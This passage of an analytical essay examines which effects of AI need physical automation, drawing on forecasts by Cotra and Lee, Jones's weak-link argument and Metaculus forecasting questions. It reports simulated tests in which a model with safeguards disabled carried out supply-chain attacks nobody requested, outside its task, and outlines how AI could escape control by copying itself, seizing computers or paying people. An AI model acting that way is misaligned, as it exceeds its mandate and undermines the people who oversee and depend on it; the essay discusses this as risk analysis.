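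Cotra and Lee both name observations that would change their minds. Cotra would push her forecast for the humanoid route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She would also conclude that progress was slower than she expected if machines weren't taking over more steps in AI production. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the price, capability and ease of repair of humanoids improved faster than he expects. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people would remain essential.

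The growth in shipments in 2026 supports Cotra's view by Lee's test. It should count for less than Lee suggests, because he meant robots that do useful work, and most of the new ones perform for audiences, greet visitors or collect data. A better test would be whether factories that finish their trials in 2027 order more robots, and how often those robots need repair.

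## Which effects of AI need physical automation and which do not

Even if factories buy few robots after their trials, AI could disrupt office work, computer security and politics. The doubters' argument applies to an effect only if it requires physical tasks and people can't do them in place of robots. The table applies both conditions to eight possible effects.

| Effect | Physical input it needs | Can people supply it? |
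|---|---|---|
| Upheaval in office jobs | Data centres and ordinary computers | Yes, and most of it already exists |
| Cyberattack and defence | Computers, and repairs if equipment is damaged | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Computers and the audience's phones | Yes, and most of it already exists |
| Discovery in mathematics and software | Computers, and more chips for large experiments | Yes, though chip factories take years to build |
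| New medicines | Laboratories, drug factories and patients | Yes, but extra workers can't shorten the waiting |
| Rapid growth in material goods | Mines, factories, transport and construction | Enough for a one-off rise, but not for growth that keeps accelerating |
| Military production | Weapons factories, metals and explosives | Yes, for some years, by leaving other industries |
| Loss of human control | Little at first, but a whole industrial economy if AI is to do without people | Yes, whether or not they know they are helping |

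All eight effects need chips and electricity, so a shortage of either would slow them all. But people already make both, and for the first four effects a shortage of capable robots hardly matters.

### Effects that need few or no robots

Effects of AI that don't need physical automation can spread quickly because they consist mostly of information. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) contrasted ideas, which any number of people can use at once, with objects such as laptops, which they can't. OpenAI can invent an algorithm once and serve it to billions of people soon afterwards. Scientists also had to design the mRNA vaccine only once, but factories had to make every dose and nurses had to inject it.

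Office work shows that an effect can be slow even when it needs no robots. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who see no widespread job losses from AI. But they find that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Jones notes that electricity and computers took decades to raise output, partly because businesses had to redesign their factories and change how they were organised. Offices may need similar changes, which better robots would not speed up.

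Cyberattacks depend less on such changes, because the attacker doesn't need the victim to reorganise anything. In a supply-chain attack, for example, someone tampers with software that other organisations then install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. No step required physical work, but the runs were simulations, so they don't show how often Astra would succeed against a real company's defences.

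Defenders also do most of their work at computers, where AI can find flaws and write fixes. But they have more physical work than attackers. If an attack damages a power station's equipment, someone has to build, deliver and install the replacement. Some industrial machines also need a technician to visit to install corrected software. A lack of robots could therefore slow recovery from an attack without slowing the attack.

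Persuasion needs even less equipment, since most people already carry a phone. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A campaign could use AI to hold millions of these conversations at once without hiring canvassers. This advantage in fundraising doesn't mean that AI could triple a party's vote, because voters have limited attention and rival campaigns can use AI too.

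OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needed no laboratory. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. According to Jones's slides, even unlimited software would raise GDP by no more than about 2%, so rapid discovery need not bring rapid economic growth. Transformation could therefore be visible in the scientific progress of fields like mathematics long before it is visible in GDP.

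### Effects that depend on physical work

Developing medicines takes physical work, but robots would remove only part of the delay, because cells still have to grow and patients still have to go through trials. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that gains like this could matter more than economic growth. If so, some of AI's most valuable benefits depend on physical work.

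The doubters' argument is strongest for rapid growth in material goods, because goods such as houses must be built as well as designed. People working under AI direction could produce a substantial one-time increase in physical output, but growth that keeps accelerating needs machines that can do the physical work, including building more such machines.

Military production is an intermediate case because a single industry can grow much faster than the whole economy by taking workers and materials from other industries. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944, using human labour. A country with highly capable AI but few robots could attempt something similar, with the AI designing the weapons and planning the factories. Its output of other goods would fall, as civilian production did in the 1940s, and it couldn't sustain this growth for decades.

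MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 taking place ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would then begin in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. Most of the real project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Faster physics research alone wouldn't have built those plants in three months, so this part of the thought experiment also requires faster construction.

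AI could also put leaders under time pressure without any extra construction, by analysing intelligence and proposing attacks faster than they could consider them, using weapons their countries already own. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

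AI systems could also escape human control without robots, by copying themselves, taking over computers or paying people to act for them. They would need robots or other machines only to become self-sufficient. Astra's unrequested attacks are a small example of AI going beyond its task, although they don't show that it could resist being shut down.

As long as AI depends on human labour, people have some leverage, because they could refuse to repair the power supply or replace broken chips. To use this leverage, they would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and accept the loss of services they relied on. Rulers also depend on their subjects' labour, and many have stayed in power for decades against their subjects' wishes. Slow progress in robotics therefore makes AI less likely to permanently replace people in the near term, but it protects much less against AI that gains power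 while people keep the machines running.

### Jones's asymmetry

Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harm sooner. A large increase in output requires improving nearly every step, whereas someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one.

In Jones's slides, making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong has only a modest effect. We can calculate the difference with the weak-link formula by assuming that 20 tasks matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

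| Change | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| One task becomes unlimited | Rises by 2% |
| 17 tasks become unlimited | Rises to 2.25 times its old level |
| One task falls by 90% | Falls by 65% |
| One task stops completely | Falls to zero |

More than doubling GDP is a large gain, though small compared with unlimited progress on 17 tasks. The losses are much larger in proportion to the number of tasks affected. The formula also overstates them because it leaves out the backups, spare stocks and repairs that keep an economy going when something fails. Its loss estimates are most accurate for the first hours or days after an attack, before anyone can find another way to do the task.

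Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that AI able to do everything the best software engineers do on a computer either exists already or will within five years. He names hacking the electric grid and the financial system as scenarios to worry about. Both fit his argument well, because much of the economy depends on each and an attacker could reach them through a network.

Some benefits are exceptions to this asymmetry. A mathematical proof or a good explanation of a medical bill can be useful by itself, without 19 other improvements. An attack also takes a series of steps, and the attacker usually has to complete all of them. If one of those steps is physical, the limit the doubters describe protects the victims.

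Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of this protection. Jones observes that they have been manageable because they are so rare. They are rare largely because enriching uranium and producing plutonium require big industrial plants, which are expensive to build and hard to hide. Even if an AI system explained bomb design perfectly, its user would still need the enriched uranium or plutonium.

Jones imagines someone using a future AI model to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. That person would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make it. In the randomised trial with novices, access to AI chatbots didn't measurably raise the share who completed the core laboratory tasks, so the physical work is an obstacle in this case.

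Physical work is a smaller obstacle to harm than to medicine. An attacker doesn't need robots if skilled people are willing to help, and a single success may be enough. A 2% success rate would ruin a drug company, but if 50 groups of attackers each had an independent 2% chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Jones also mentions a hacker attacking a virology laboratory, where other people have already done the building and gathered the materials.

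In a pandemic, physical work would also slow the defence more than the attack, because a virus copies itself while every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured. Regulators also need time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. So Jones's asymmetry applies strongly to cyberattacks and largely to pandemics, but hardly at all to nuclear weapons, where the attacker faces the slowest physical step.

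Jones uses the size of the possible harm to argue for much more spending on safety. American policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges in his slides that the calculation leaves out how well the money would work, so it shows the value of a complete solution, not how much to spend on the methods available now. He thinks spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, would be easy to justify.

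### How forecasting questions treat physical tasks

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on whether "matching people" includes physical work. Two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, appear to separate cognitive from physical ability.

A system could meet all the criteria of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* using only a computer. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists two of them: answering the mathematics questions in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the required skills and be able to explain how it works.

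The second question concerns the "first general AI system". Its criteria include a two-hour test in which judges try to tell the system from a person, using text, images and sound. The system must also control a robot to assemble a detailed model car from human-readable instructions. The assembly is a demanding test of manipulation, since robots in early 2026 could do only some of the steps in assembling IKEA furniture.

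In late July 2026, Metaculus' median forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one, a gap of just over four years. Another version of the page gives September 2027 for the weakly general system, which would make the gap about five years.

The stronger question has harder cognitive tests as well as the model car, so this gap isn't only an estimate of how far robotics lags behind cognitive AI. Some forecasters may think that a system will need extra years to get through two hours of hostile questioning.

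The difference between two medians can also be far from the typical delay. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely.

| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2028 and 2032, are four years apart, but none of the three scenarios has a four-year delay, and in two of them the delay is one year. The Metaculus comparison is even less exact because the two questions don't have the same set of forecasters.

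The forecast dates may partly reflect how long it will take for someone to run the tests. Leading systems can already do much harder mathematics than the SAT, but a company gains little by running every required test on a single model. The Decoder's older article gives a median forecast of January 2026 for the weakly general system, down from October 2042 about a year before. January 2026 passed with the question still open.

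Forecasts of when the general system will arrive have moved later even as AI has improved. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the median forecast in February 2025 was mid-2030. It was September 2032 in a copy of the forecast page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. Doubts about robots could explain the change, but so could a different mix of forecasters or a stricter reading of the other tests.

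The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves out almost all physical work. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

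A definition with almost no physical work produced a date 15 to 18 years later than one that includes a robot. The word "every" probably accounts for some of the gap, since a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a poor judge or a mediocre diplomat. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set their standard at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but only across "a wide range of non-physical tasks", and AI could meet that standard much earlier. The choice of forecasters matters too. The headline dates alone don't show whether two groups disagree about robots, office work or what counts as AGI.

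Metaculus could measure the robotics delay more directly by asking the same forecasters how long the model car will take once a system has passed all the other tests. The answer would cover only one successful demonstration, and mass production, which Lee guesses will take 10 to 20 years, would come after that.
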